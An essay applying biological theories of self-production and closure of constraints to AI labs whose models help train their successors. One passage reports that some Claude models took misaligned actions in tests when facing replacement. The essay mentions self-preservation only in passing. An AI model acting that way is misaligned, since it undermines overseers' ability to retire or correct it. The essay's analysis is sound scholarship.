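# Whether AI systems that maintain and train their successors make AI labs self-producing

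## What self-production means and why AI labs raise the question

Philosophers and theoretical biologists call a system self-producing when its working parts make, repair and replace one another, and the system lasts because they do. A mammal's body is an example. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, and the blood brings oxygen and nutrients to every tissue, including the heart's own muscle, and carries waste away. The cells of the heart and vessels need this supply to replace their proteins, which keep breaking down. If the heart, the vessels or the cells stop working for long, the others soon stop too.

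Companies that build large AI models now do something that looks similar. Their models write much of the code that trains and runs later models, produce and grade some of the training data, and help operate the computers. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Whether this is self-production or only resembles it depends on ideas that biologists and philosophers developed for organisms.

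A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds weight to the chest, but only pumping is its function. A function comes with a norm, a standard for judging whether a part works well, badly or not at all. A heart is faulty if it pumps weakly, but not if it merely thumps softly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), most philosophers want a theory of function to allow for this kind of failure and to distinguish functions from lucky benefits, such as the nose's ability to hold up glasses.

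Self-maintenance is a broader idea than self-production, and it also applies to some nonliving things. A system maintains itself when its activity helps keep up the conditions that the activity needs. A candle flame, for example, keeps the temperature high enough for wax vapor to burn, vaporizes more wax, and draws in fresh oxygen as the hot air rises. An organism also builds the parts that do the work. Leonardo Bich's *Biological Organization* (2024) contrasts organisms with artifacts on this point. Artifacts often have tough parts that last for years without doing anything, but someone outside has to make them, and a broken part stays broken. Organisms have fragile parts and must keep working to replace them.

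An organism can be self-producing and still take in energy and matter from outside. Bich follows a molecule of sugar through a mammal: the gut absorbs it, the bloodstream distributes it, and liver cells store some of it for later. The sugar comes from outside, but the body makes the gut lining, vessels and enzymes that handle it. This dependence on outside energy and matter is called material openness. Theorists regard it as fully compatible with closure of constraints, their term for the mutual upkeep of the structures that channel such flows. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise equates autonomy with this closure, not with isolation. A data center's reliance on grid electricity therefore does not by itself settle whether an AI lab is self-producing.

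### Two accounts of function

On the etiological account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favored earlier parts of its kind. This is why pumping is the heart's norm, even though the heart has many other effects. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) is a classic defense of this view. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates it with zebra stripes, which on the leading theory deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring because flies avoided them, which is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. Garson stresses that a trait's history alone determines its function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. The account can therefore easily explain malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, since it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped.

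On the organizational account, a part's function depends on what the part does now. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) sets out three conditions for a part to have a function. The part helps to maintain the organization of a system, that organization produces and maintains the part, and the system makes several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. The heart meets all three. A candle flame also maintains itself, but none of its parts has a function, because they all sustain a single pattern in the same way and so fail the third condition.

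The loop in these conditions ties norms to how the system maintains itself now. The body maintains the heart, but it can do so only while blood circulates. If the heart stops pumping, the body that maintains it fails. The heart therefore has to pump if it and the body are to go on existing, regardless of what an observer finds interesting about hearts. Mossio and colleagues conclude that the conditions under which a self-maintaining system can exist are the norms of its activity. They do not mean that every part with a function is vital. People can live without a spleen, for instance, because the body shifts to a way of maintaining itself that does not need one.

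The two accounts usually agree about hearts but disagree about parts whose history and present role differ. Mossio and colleagues object that an etiological function describes only a system's ancestors, not the system being observed. Defenders of the etiological account reply that only history provides a principled way to distinguish a real function from a useful accident.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez also question whether the organizational account is distinct from its historical rival, in an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A sperm cell does nothing to maintain the body that made it. To give it a function, organizational theorists treat parent and offspring as stages of one longer-lasting organization, and Artiga and Martínez argue that this makes the account a historical one. A model that helps to train its successor is in much the same position as the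 sperm cell, because its work does not obviously contribute to its own survival.

The source of the norm is easier to explain for tools. A hammer is good or bad at driving nails because people make and use hammers for that purpose, and driving nails does not help the hammer continue to exist. Bich calls a tool's purpose extrinsic and an organism's purpose intrinsic. AI models seem to have extrinsic purposes, as hammers do. Mossio and colleagues thought their account could probably cover artifacts as well as organisms, but left the question for later work.

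### How a model is made, run and replaced

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, divides the work into stages, though in practice these overlap and developers often go back and forth between them.

Developers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples (for text, the task is usually to predict what comes next), and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of general information but is not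 yet adapted to a particular use.

Later training adapts the base model to give the answers developers want. Developers may train it further on examples of those answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward can come from people's judgments about which answers are better. For mathematics and computer code, it can also come from checking whether the answer is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of human labor, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce the labor.

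Developers train a model, test it and train it again until the results satisfy them. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, for example, the AI company Anthropic tested it on software engineering, mathematics, scientific reasoning, health care and professional office work, among other things, and compared it with earlier Claude models. Tests like these help a lab judge its models. They are also the most visible norms in the whole process, and people chose them.

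To deploy the finished model, engineers load its weights onto chips in data centers, connect it to a chat window or other software, and add filters and tools. Each time a customer or an employee sends a request, the chips calculate a response. This does not change the weights, so when developers want the model to behave differently, they train it further or build another. The chips need power, cooling and repair for as long as the service lasts.

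Anthropic eventually retires old models to free capacity for new releases, as its *Model deprecations* explains. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, and the same update announced that Opus 3 would stay available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to developers. Retirement differs from the replacement of a protein, which happens because the protein has broken down. Opus 3 still worked, and the same weights went on answering requests from some users after Anthropic withdrew it from general service.

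A model may also behave as if it wanted to avoid retirement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests, meaning actions against their developers' intentions, when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. This behavior alone does not show self-maintenance, because acting to stay in service is different from producing the chips, power and code that keep a model in service. A system can also maintain itself without trying to, as a flame does.

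In this report, a model is the successor of an earlier model if the earlier one contributed to its training, data, code or evaluation. By this definition, most new models from the leading labs are successors. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the new code.

### Getting better and staying alive

Discussions of AI that builds AI are usually about recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, which is then better at making the next AI. ABC News reports that some labs count any AI feedback on improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the stricter definition of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point.

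Self-improvement differs from self-production, and a system can have either without the other. Anthropic's own tests show a system improving while others keep it running. With each new release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the starting speed on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. This is a large gain in a skill used directly to build models, but people chose the task and the measure of success, and the test didn't involve making chips or supplying power. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that could hold progress back.

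The bacterium *Synechococcus*, which Bich describes, is an example of the opposite case. It photosynthesizes during the day and captures nitrogen at night, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would poison the enzyme that captures nitrogen. An internal clock switches the relevant genes on and off. The cell rebuilds its own machinery throughout, but this routine doesn't make it better at photosynthesis. Its descendants may improve through natural selection, but a cell does not need to improve to keep itself going.

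The difference between self-improvement and self-production affects what counts as evidence. Rapidly rising test scores show how fast models are improving, but they are almost no evidence of who replaces a failed power supply. Even recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense could take place in buildings that people construct, on chips that people manufacture. If AI and robots took over the repair and replacement of everything the models run on, the case for self-production would be far stronger than it is today, even if models had stopped improving altogether.

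Where one draws the boundary also matters. A boundary around the software excludes the machines it runs on, and one around the machines excludes the people who build and repair them. A lab with its staff includes many more of the parts that do the upkeep, but some of those parts are people, who were producing themselves long before labs existed. So one question is whether any system of models, machines and labs produces itself, and if so, which one. A second question is about the standards that apply to the models. A deployed model that writes broken code already fails by its user's standard, as a blunt saw does. Would it also have norms of its own, as a heart does, if it belonged to a system that produced and maintained it, and its work helped to keep that system going?

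## Closure of constraints and how to test for it

A theory of self-production needs a way to tell an organism from a mere cycle. In the water cycle, for example, rain feeds rivers, rivers run into the sea, and the sea supplies the vapor for more rain, but the cycle is not alive. Montévil and Mossio (2015) offer a definition for this purpose in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They build on the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism makes everything that acts as an efficient cause within it, and on Stuart Kauffman, who described organisms as using energy to rebuild the structures that channel their energy. They considered Rosen's version too abstract to guide work on real systems.

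### Constraints, dependence and closure

The definition starts from a process in which A becomes B. For example, oxygen in the lungs becomes oxygen next to a muscle cell. C is a constraint on the process at a time scale τ if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Over time τ, what happens to B under the influence of C differs from what would happen without it.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, over the same time τ.

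Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, and without them it would only diffuse. They also keep their shape while the blood circulates, although the body grows new ones over longer periods. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds a molecule but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction, and it breaks down only over much longer times. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the process and the time scale.

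Constraints channel energy and matter without supplying them. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which pushes the blood along. In their account, the push comes from chemical energy that each beat uses up in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which is almost the same after a beat as before.

Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ at time scale τ₁ depends on C₂ if C₂ constrains, at time scale τ₂, a process that produces the aspects of C₁ that matter for its role. For example, an enzyme depends on messenger RNA and on the ribosomes that read it to build proteins. The dependence is direct if, for at least one of those aspects, no other process at τ₂ contributes after the one that C₂ constrains. In an animal cell, an enzyme's final shape depends only indirectly on messenger RNA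 because other proteins finish the folding later, but the number of copies of the enzyme depends directly on messenger RNA.

A set of constraints realizes overall closure if every member meets two requirements:

1. It depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A closed set realizes strict closure if it cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, the constraints of two unrelated bacteria would count as one system. Montévil and Mossio normally use "closure" to mean strict closure.

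### A bacterium in a flask

Suppose biologists give a bacterium a jellyfish gene that makes it glow green, then grow it in warm broth. Five of the constraints at work show how the definition applies.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time the process takes | What makes it | What it helps to make or maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA polymerase | Copying genes into RNA | About a minute for a ribosome's long strands | Ribosomes | Ribosomes |
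| Ribosomes | Linking amino acids into proteins | Less than a minute for a typical protein | RNA polymerase, which makes their RNA | The three proteins in this table |
| CTP synthase | Turning one building block of RNA into another, CTP | A fraction of a second | Ribosomes | Ribosomes, by way of their RNA |
| Green fluorescent protein | Turning blue light into green | Billionths of a second | Ribosomes | Nothing in the cell |
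| Flask wall | Keeping the broth around the cell | Hours or days | Glassmakers | The whole cell |

RNA polymerase, ribosomes and CTP synthase form the closed set. Ribosomes build the other two, RNA polymerase makes the RNA that forms much of each ribosome, and CTP synthase supplies material for that RNA. The green protein depends on the ribosomes but maintains nothing, so it is outside the set. The flask helps to maintain the cell, but it is also outside the set because the cell does not make flasks. Montévil and Mossio draw an abstract network of the same kind, in which three of five constraints form a closed set, one is only a product and one is only a producer.

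CTP synthase acts much faster than a ribosome can build it, so the enzyme depends on something slower than itself. The ribosome in turn depends on the much faster enzyme, which has to act hundreds of times to supply the RNA for a single ribosome. Montévil and Mossio point out that every closed set must contain both slow and fast dependence. The times cannot keep getting longer around a loop, because the loop returns to where it began.

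Removing the green protein leaves the loop intact. The antibiotic rifampicin breaks the loop by stopping RNA polymerase from starting new RNA strands. Ribosomes keep building proteins from existing messenger RNA for some minutes, but the cell can no longer replace its ribosomes, and soon it cannot replace its RNA polymerase either. A test lasting only a minute would miss the break. Losing CTP synthase also stops growth, unless the biologists add a substance to the broth that the cell can convert into CTP. RNA polymerase and ribosomes then keep making each other, with an outside supply replacing the enzyme's product, which material openness allows.

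Removing something can also give a misleading result. Smashing the flask may kill the bacterium, even though the flask is not in the closed set. A system may also survive the loss of a part that was in the set, as a person can live without a spleen. A test for closure therefore has to establish what produces each part, as well as what happens without it.

The example leaves out DNA, the cell membrane and thousands of other constraints. Montévil and Mossio accept that any real description is partial and ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the description available. The heart and lungs, for instance, depend on each other, but only the whole set of organs is closed. By this rule, the three bacterial constraints count as closed only if the available description leaves out the rest of the cell.

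The search can start with loops, because *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) restates the definition for networks of arrows and proves that every closed network contains a cycle. It also concludes that a strictly closed network is a single ring, because no smaller part of it may be closed. The bacterial example would fail on that reading, since RNA polymerase and ribosomes already form a ring without CTP synthase. Montévil and Mossio's looser wording suits organisms better. They expect organisms to contain many overlapping loops, because so many constraints depend on the same membrane and ribosomes.

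### Rivers and flames

A river bed is a constraint on the water because it directs the flow and hardly changes in the hours the water takes to pass. Over centuries the river also carves the bed, so the flow helps to produce what channels it. But the bed is only one constraint, and closure requires it to depend on another constraint that it helps to maintain. The water cycle lacks closure for a different reason. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another but, according to Montévil and Mossio, do not constrain one another, and the ground and the sun that drive the cycle are external to it.

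The candle flame is the standard borderline case. *A Tale of Two Principles* reports that Mossio and his coauthors criticized Rosen's and the biologist Francisco Varela's earlier ideas of closure for not distinguishing living things from candle flames. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) uses closure to mark the step from a flame to a cell.

In 2009, though, Mossio and colleagues still counted flames as closed. They defined closure as a circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale events that sustain it. A liquid heated from below also has this relation. At a certain temperature its molecules begin to circulate in six-sided cells, and each cell determines which way its molecules turn. Mossio and colleagues said that flames and heated liquids lacked differentiation, which requires several distinct structures that make different contributions. A flame's many chemicals do not count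 as such structures.

The 2015 definition of closure includes differentiation, since a single pattern has no other constraint to depend on. Moreno and Mossio's conditions for a function changed to match. The later version, as quoted in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, requires closure where the 2009 version required differentiation.

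### A lathe and a milling machine

Taken literally, the definition surprisingly counts some man-made systems as closed. For example, a workshop might have a lathe that can turn new shafts for a milling machine, and a milling machine that can cut new gears for the lathe. Each machine guides a job lasting about an hour and is almost unchanged afterward, though it wears out over the years. Both machines are therefore constraints, and each depends directly on the other, so the pair meets the definition.

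But a machinist sets up every cut, and the machines don't help produce machinists. The pair still passes the test because it requires only one of each member's makers to be in the set. The machinist counts as an external constraint, like the flask. Such loops are easy to find in industry, and finding one doesn't show how much of the upkeep comes from outside.

The arrows in a closure diagram also have to represent real processes. *A Matter of Time* holds that these diagrams only identify candidates for closure, and that confirming them takes evidence about materials, timing and the effects of interventions. In the workshop, that means waiting until a shaft wears out and checking whether the replacement is made on the lathe or bought from a supplier.

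Adding the machinist to the set does not straightforwardly produce strict closure. Montévil and Mossio consider a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but their dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body. The group would then have overall closure but not strict closure. Montévil and Mossio offer this as a supposition and leave the detailed analysis for later. The machinist's dependence on the lathe is even less direct, since it runs through customers, wages and meals.

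For systems that do depend on each other directly, such as two symbiotic cells, Montévil and Mossio propose a measure of degree called the tendency to closure. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies in the larger closed system that take place inside a volume V. As V expands across the first cell, K(V) rises steeply. It levels off in the space between the cells and rises again in the second. The increase for each small addition of volume, δK, therefore shows two dense clusters, even though the cells together form one closed system. The proposal is preliminary, but it captures a difference between the machinist and the lathe in the workshop that the yes-or-no definition misses. A volume around the machinist would contain an enormous number of dependencies, while one around the lathe would contain almost none.

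### Whether the definition admits too much

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that organizational accounts assign functions to far too many things. He borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose in a laboratory leaks a noxious chemical that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but knocking them out is not its function. The 2015 definition easily excludes this case, because the leak does not maintain another constraint that in turn maintains it.

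Panic disorder is harder to exclude. A person notices an odd sensation, perhaps light-headedness during yoga, mistakes it for a heart attack, and the fear sets off a panic attack. Afterward they watch for such sensations more closely, which makes further attacks more likely. They also avoid the yoga posture, so they never learn that it is harmless. Garson concedes that differentiation probably rules out candle flames, but the parts of this "panic system" are differentiated because vigilance, false beliefs and the attacks themselves all sustain it in different ways. Yet it seems wrong, medically and intuitively, to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant.

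The example also seems to meet the 2015 definition. A false belief about yoga and the habit of avoidance both shape how someone reacts to a dizzy spell, and both outlast it. The belief sustains the habit, which keeps the belief from being disproved.

The best reply uses the rule about largest sets. A panic disorder exists within a person, who is a closed system, so the disorder is not closed in its own right. Garson anticipates a similar reply, that only contributions to a whole organism count, and objects that organizational theorists also want to find functions in ecosystems. The rule about largest sets avoids this objection because it applies to any closed system, living or not. But it may also exclude the workshop, because the lathe and the milling machine belong to an economy that smelts steel, trains machinists and makes machine tools. If that economy is closed, the workshop is not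 closed in its own right, just as the panic disorder is not.

A second reply distinguishes closure from circular causation in general. Cuciniello explains in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026) that the circular relations in a physical cycle hold between elements that exist independently of them. Billiard balls on a frictionless table could collide forever without producing any of the balls. This shows that feedback is not the same as closure, though it is less convincing against panic disorder, where the attacks do help to maintain the beliefs. Rubin, Roli and colleagues apply the point in *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) to language models that use tools, keep memories and learn from human ratings. In their view, information and updates circulate in these loops, but the loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible.

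Garson leaves open the possibility that the parts of a panic disorder have functions. He is willing to give functions to parts of a tumor, which harm the patient but help the tumor grow. But he thinks the fact that something helps itself persist, even in a complex way, is the wrong sort of evidence that its parts have functions. If he is right, a workshop could make all its own parts and need no machinist, and that alone would not give its parts functions. To show that they had functions, one would have to find natural selection or something comparable in the workshop's history.

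### Who decides what counts as a constraint

Other critics doubt that closure is an objective property. They argue that the number of constraints in a system and the relations between them depend on how an investigator chooses to describe the system, and that even a candle flame is closed under a more thorough description.

Hot air rising from a candle flame draws in cooler air from the sides, which brings oxygen and cools the outside of the candle. The outer wax stays solid while the middle melts, forming a cup that holds liquid wax for the wick. The air current keeps its pattern while any particular puff of air passes through, and the cup keeps its shape while a little wax climbs the wick, so both are constraints. Each maintains the other, because the current cools the cup's rim and the cup holds the fuel that heats the air.

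The cup and the current form a closed pair only if the current depends directly on the cup. If an investigator treats the climb of the wax and its burning as one process, the dependence is direct and the pair is closed. If the investigator treats them as two, the dependence is indirect, because the cup channels only the climb and the burning comes afterward. Montévil and Mossio allow investigators to group processes or to describe them in more detail, so their rules seem to permit both answers. Dropping the requirement that the dependence be direct would settle the matter, but then anything in the surroundings that a cell helps to maintain, however indirectly, might count as part of the cell.

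The flame can exist without the current. In orbit, where hot air does not rise, a candle can still burn for a time with a small, round flame. This counts against one answer a defender could give in the spirit of the 2009 account, that the current and the flame are one pattern under two names. A more promising answer is that the investigator chooses the process and the time scale, but not the result. Once those choices are made, it is a matter of fact whether an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes through it unchanged. The candle also has only a handful of such dependencies, while a bacterium has thousands. This answer preserves the contrast between flames and cells, but makes it one of degree.

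The same problem affects the workshop. The lathe and the milling machine are closed if the lathe is a single item on the list. But if the list includes the lathe's cast-iron bed, motor, bearings and gears separately, most of them depend on nothing in the workshop, because foundries and factories elsewhere supply them. A fair test of a man-made system would fix the list of parts, the processes and the time scales before drawing any arrows, then check whether other reasonable choices change the answer.

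### Closure as a model

Researchers can also use closure as a theoretical model rather than as a definition of life or function. Sadi Carnot's 19th-century ideal engine is a model of this kind. It helps engineers understand the limits of real engines, though Carnot did not mean it as a plan for building one. Such models gain generality by leaving things out, so it is no surprise if they also fit some odd cases, such as panic disorders. Their value depends on whether they help people design experiments and explain the results. Biologists have used closure in this way to study how breast cells form tissue in a three-dimensional culture, where they can add or remove constraints and see what each contributes.

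Montévil and Mossio give this reading some support. They call their account of closure very general and schematic, and say others might use it to develop models. But they also say closure is a distinctive kind of causation at work in organisms, which is a claim about the organisms themselves.

Treating closure as a model makes the test easier to apply to a man-made system. A closure diagram of the workshop is good if it correctly predicts which machine's loss would stop work and how long the workshop could last on spare parts. Nobody has to decide whether the workshop is really closed. But the diagram then supports weaker conclusions about norms. Mossio and colleagues derived norms from closure because they took it to be a fact about the system, independent of anyone's interests. If closure is only a useful description, the standard that a worn gear fails to meet comes from the person who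 drew the diagram, not from the workshop itself.

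## Three systems that might be closed: software, machines, and labs with their people

An AI lab depends on thousands of things, but ten cover most of what it needs to make and run its models. The table treats these ten as constraints. The times are approximate, and the last column lists only the most immediate sources of renewal.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time the process takes | How long the constraint lasts | What renews it |
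|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turning a request into a response | Seconds, or hours for a long task | Months or years in service | Training a successor |
| Training code | Setting the next model's weights | Weeks or months | One or a few training runs | Models and engineers |
| Training data | Setting the next model's weights | Weeks or months | Years, though it goes out of date | People who write things, and models that generate text |
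| Graders (programs or people that score outputs) | Rewarding some outputs and penalizing others | Seconds or minutes per output | One or a few training runs | Models, engineers and expert raters |
| Serving software | Sending requests to chips and returning the answers | Seconds | Days or months between versions | Models and engineers |
| Chips | Turning electric currents into calculations | Billionths of a second per step | Several years | Chip factories |
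| Cooling and power equipment | Bringing electricity in and taking heat out | Seconds or minutes | A decade or more, with repairs | Technicians and manufacturers |
| Chip factories | Turning silicon wafers into chips | Months | Decades, with constant repairs | Technicians, builders and toolmakers |
| Staff | Deciding what to build, then checking and fixing it | Minutes to years | Years in a job | Hiring and training, and the homes, farms and schools behind them |
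| Money and legal permission | Hiring, buying, building and selling | Days to years | Months for a budget, years for a permit | Customers, investors and governments |

Training does not use up data the way manufacturing uses up raw material. The files are unchanged afterward, just as messenger RNA is unchanged after a ribosome reads it. Training instead changes the new model's weights, which usually start as random numbers.

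Money is harder to classify. Montévil and Mossio discuss ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, and conclude that it is not a constraint on a reaction that uses up its energy. By the same reasoning, the cash a lab spends on chips is part of the flow, like the sugar a body burns. A budget or a permit is a constraint, because it shapes many purchases and remains in place after each one.

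### The code-and-weights loop

The smallest loop in the table joins the weights to the training code. Suppose a model spends one day writing the code for its successor's training run, and the run then takes 60 days.

The weights are a constraint on the writing of the code. Without them, the same instructions would not produce the same program, and the weights do not change while the model works. The code is a constraint on the training. It determines how each error adjusts the new weights and, apart from occasional patches, stays the same for the 60 days. The new weights therefore depend on the code, which depends on the old weights.

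Labs already work somewhat like this. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and a securities filing by the company put the share above 90% for September. Both figures cover the company's code in general, not just training code.

Closure also requires direct dependence, meaning that no later process finishes making the thing produced. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, people at Anthropic now direct and review while Claude writes. If an engineer rewrites a line that Claude drafted, that line depends directly on the engineer. But the definition requires direct dependence in only one relevant aspect, so any line the engineer leaves unchanged meets the requirement, unless the engineer's approval counts as part of making the code.

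The pair also meets the requirement for both slow and fast dependence. The code guides a 60-day process and takes one day to make, a difference of +59 days, while the weights guide a one-day process and take 60 days to make, a difference of −59 days. A loop of two passes this check almost automatically, because its two differences always cancel.

One model writes the code that helps to make a different model's weights, so the loop closes only if "the weights" means a continuing line of models. Montévil and Mossio allow something similar when they say cells replace individual enzymes but repair the population of enzymes. This is still a large assumption, because whether a successor continues the same system is open to dispute.

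Even with that assumption granted, the loop isn't enough to make a system self-producing. If it were, ordinary software would have been self-producing for decades. GCC is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can follow. Programmers use it to build the Linux kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and files, and they build new versions of GCC on computers that run Linux. Each program channels the making of the other and comes through unchanged, so the pair meets the definition as well as the lathe and the milling machine do, even though people write both programs.

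The AI loop is more substantial than GCC's because GCC translates choices that programmers have already made, while a model that writes training code determines many of the details itself. Bich also gives small loops some support. He writes that one can identify a closed system by tracing a minimal loop of constraints that achieves a form of self-maintenance, without tracing every interaction.

The loop does not settle whether the code and the weights maintain themselves or only contribute to the self-maintenance of something larger. Under the rule about largest sets, the pair does not count as closed if it belongs to a larger closed set. Finding out whether anything here is closed therefore requires looking for such a set.

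### Three candidates

The software lineage consists of successive models and the code and data that people and models use to make and run them. It covers the first five rows of the table. Chips, power and staff are part of its surroundings, like the flask and broth around a bacterium.

For the system to be closed, each of the five would have to help renew at least one of the others and get help with its own renewal from at least one of them. The weights would take part in nearly every loop, much as ribosomes do in a cell, because a model can help train its successor by writing code, generating data and grading outputs. Serving software also contributes, because a model cannot do any of this unless a program runs it.

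Under the literal definition, a little model-written code and a few batches of model-written data would bring this system much closer to closure. A stricter standard would require the five to renew one another without human help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a similar test for a property it calls "maintenance closure." Testers alter the interfaces and software libraries that an AI system relies on, and no human may patch the system. The system passes if it keeps a set share of its original score for a set number of days.

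A system could pass without making any of its own parts, so passing does not show closure of constraints. But a lab could adapt the test by letting its models produce several successors in a row, with no human changes to the code, data or graders, and checking whether the last one still works. Chips last for years and training runs take weeks or months, so several generations could pass on mostly the same hardware. The same paper also disables newly added tools to confirm that a gain came from them. Removing the models' contributions in the same way would show whether training needs them.

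The machine system adds chips, data centers, power, factories and robots, but no people. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) points out that automobiles do not build the parts that direct their release of energy. A data center does not build its own chips, transformers or pumps either. To do without outside suppliers, the system has to include the factories that make these things, and its machines have to repair and eventually replace those factories.

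In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described a system of this kind in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A closed system only has to replace its parts, but Cotra's would also have to grow, eventually by finding new raw materials and inventing new technology.

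Under her definition, an AI with the skill to run power plants might not be self-sufficient if people still ran them, because it might be unable to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Closure likewise depends on what actually produces the parts, not on what could. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when a self-sufficient AI might exist. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%.

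The machine system has a simple loop of its own. Chips control the machines in chip factories, so chips and factories have helped to make each other since long before AI models wrote code. If chips run the models but the models do nothing for the chips, the hardware supports the code-and-weights loop from outside. Under the rule about largest sets, the two loops become one system once models also help to make chips or maintain factories.

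The lab system includes the models, the machines, and the people and institutions that run them. For it to be closed, something in the system would have to help renew the staff. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the definition covers only the features of a constraint that matter to its role. One such feature is an engineer's knowledge of the lab's own training system, which comes directly from colleagues, internal documents and models that can explain the code.

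But a law firm in 1900 could also have met this condition if its partners wrote the manuals that trained the next partners, so this kind of closure would not show that AI had made a lab self-producing. The software lineage is different because some of its loops no longer run through people, as they did before models could write code or produce useful data.

### Where the system ends

A lab is easier to call closed if its people are included, because they do whatever the models and machines cannot. But people need upkeep too, from families that raise them, farms that feed them, and states that educate and protect them.

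Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, raised a similar difficulty about machines. She found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could take over the many jobs further up the supply chain. That explains how AI might come to do the work, but not where the system's boundary would be. Lee's example of a mine in Chile makes the boundary even harder to draw. If robots can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there for the rest, and that person needs food, housing and a doctor.

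After enough of these steps, the system becomes what the Earth scientist Peter Haff calls the technosphere. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) describes the technosphere as a new, interconnected, planet-wide layer of the Earth system in which people build the technology.

Closure is supposed to stop this growth. Montévil and Mossio say that, in principle, the constraints subject to closure make up the system and everything else belongs to its environment. Bich describes a similar test that the ecologist Charbel El-Hani and colleagues developed for ecosystems. Something is inside an ecosystem if it depends on constraints there and enables others. Fire can be inside, for example, if the vegetation constrains the fire and the fire helps maintain the ecosystem. A condition that affects the ecosystem without directly depending on it is outside.

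A farm that feeds a lab's engineers easily passes half of this test. It passes the other half if long chains of payments count. The lab pays its engineers, the engineers buy food, and the farmer spends some of the money on repairing a tractor. Counting such chains would put the farm inside the system, along with almost everything else in the economy.

If only direct dependence counts, both the farm and the chip factories are outside the system. A lab supports the factories mostly by paying for chips, while other companies' technicians and suppliers do the repairs. That leaves the software lineage and perhaps the training of staff. Closure does draw a boundary, but it lies well inside the lab on this strict reading and far beyond it on a loose one.

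Biologists have a similar problem with ecosystems. Bich reports that the philosopher Christopher Lean argues that closed ecosystems may be impossible to find outside a few special cases. One is the bromeliad, a plant that supports spiders' webs and holds small pools of water. The spiders catch insects, and microorganisms in the pools break down the remains, which supply the plant with nitrogen. El-Hani and colleagues reply that ecosystems are less cohesive than organisms, so identifying some of the constraints is enough, provided that they form a loop. On this view, a lab could count as closed without anyone tracing its links to every farm, but Linux and GCC would count as closed too.

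A better case for a boundary around the lab comes from comparing it to a body made of cells. Both body and cell are closed, but Montévil and Mossio place them at different levels. A single cell usually has a negligible effect on the body's upkeep, so only tissues and organs act as constraints at the body's level. Similarly, most employees can leave without much effect on a lab, but the workforce as a whole lasts and keeps shaping the lab's work. The lab could then be closed at its own level, with each employee a separate closed system inside it. A serious weakness of this comparison is that a body feeds its cells and grows new ones, while a lab relies on others to feed and raise its workers.

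*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) allows in principle for closed systems larger than an organism, and mentions symbioses, ecosystems and even large climate systems that include living things. It calls a system nonbiological only if none of its essential constraints is a living thing, so a lab with its staff would not be nonbiological.

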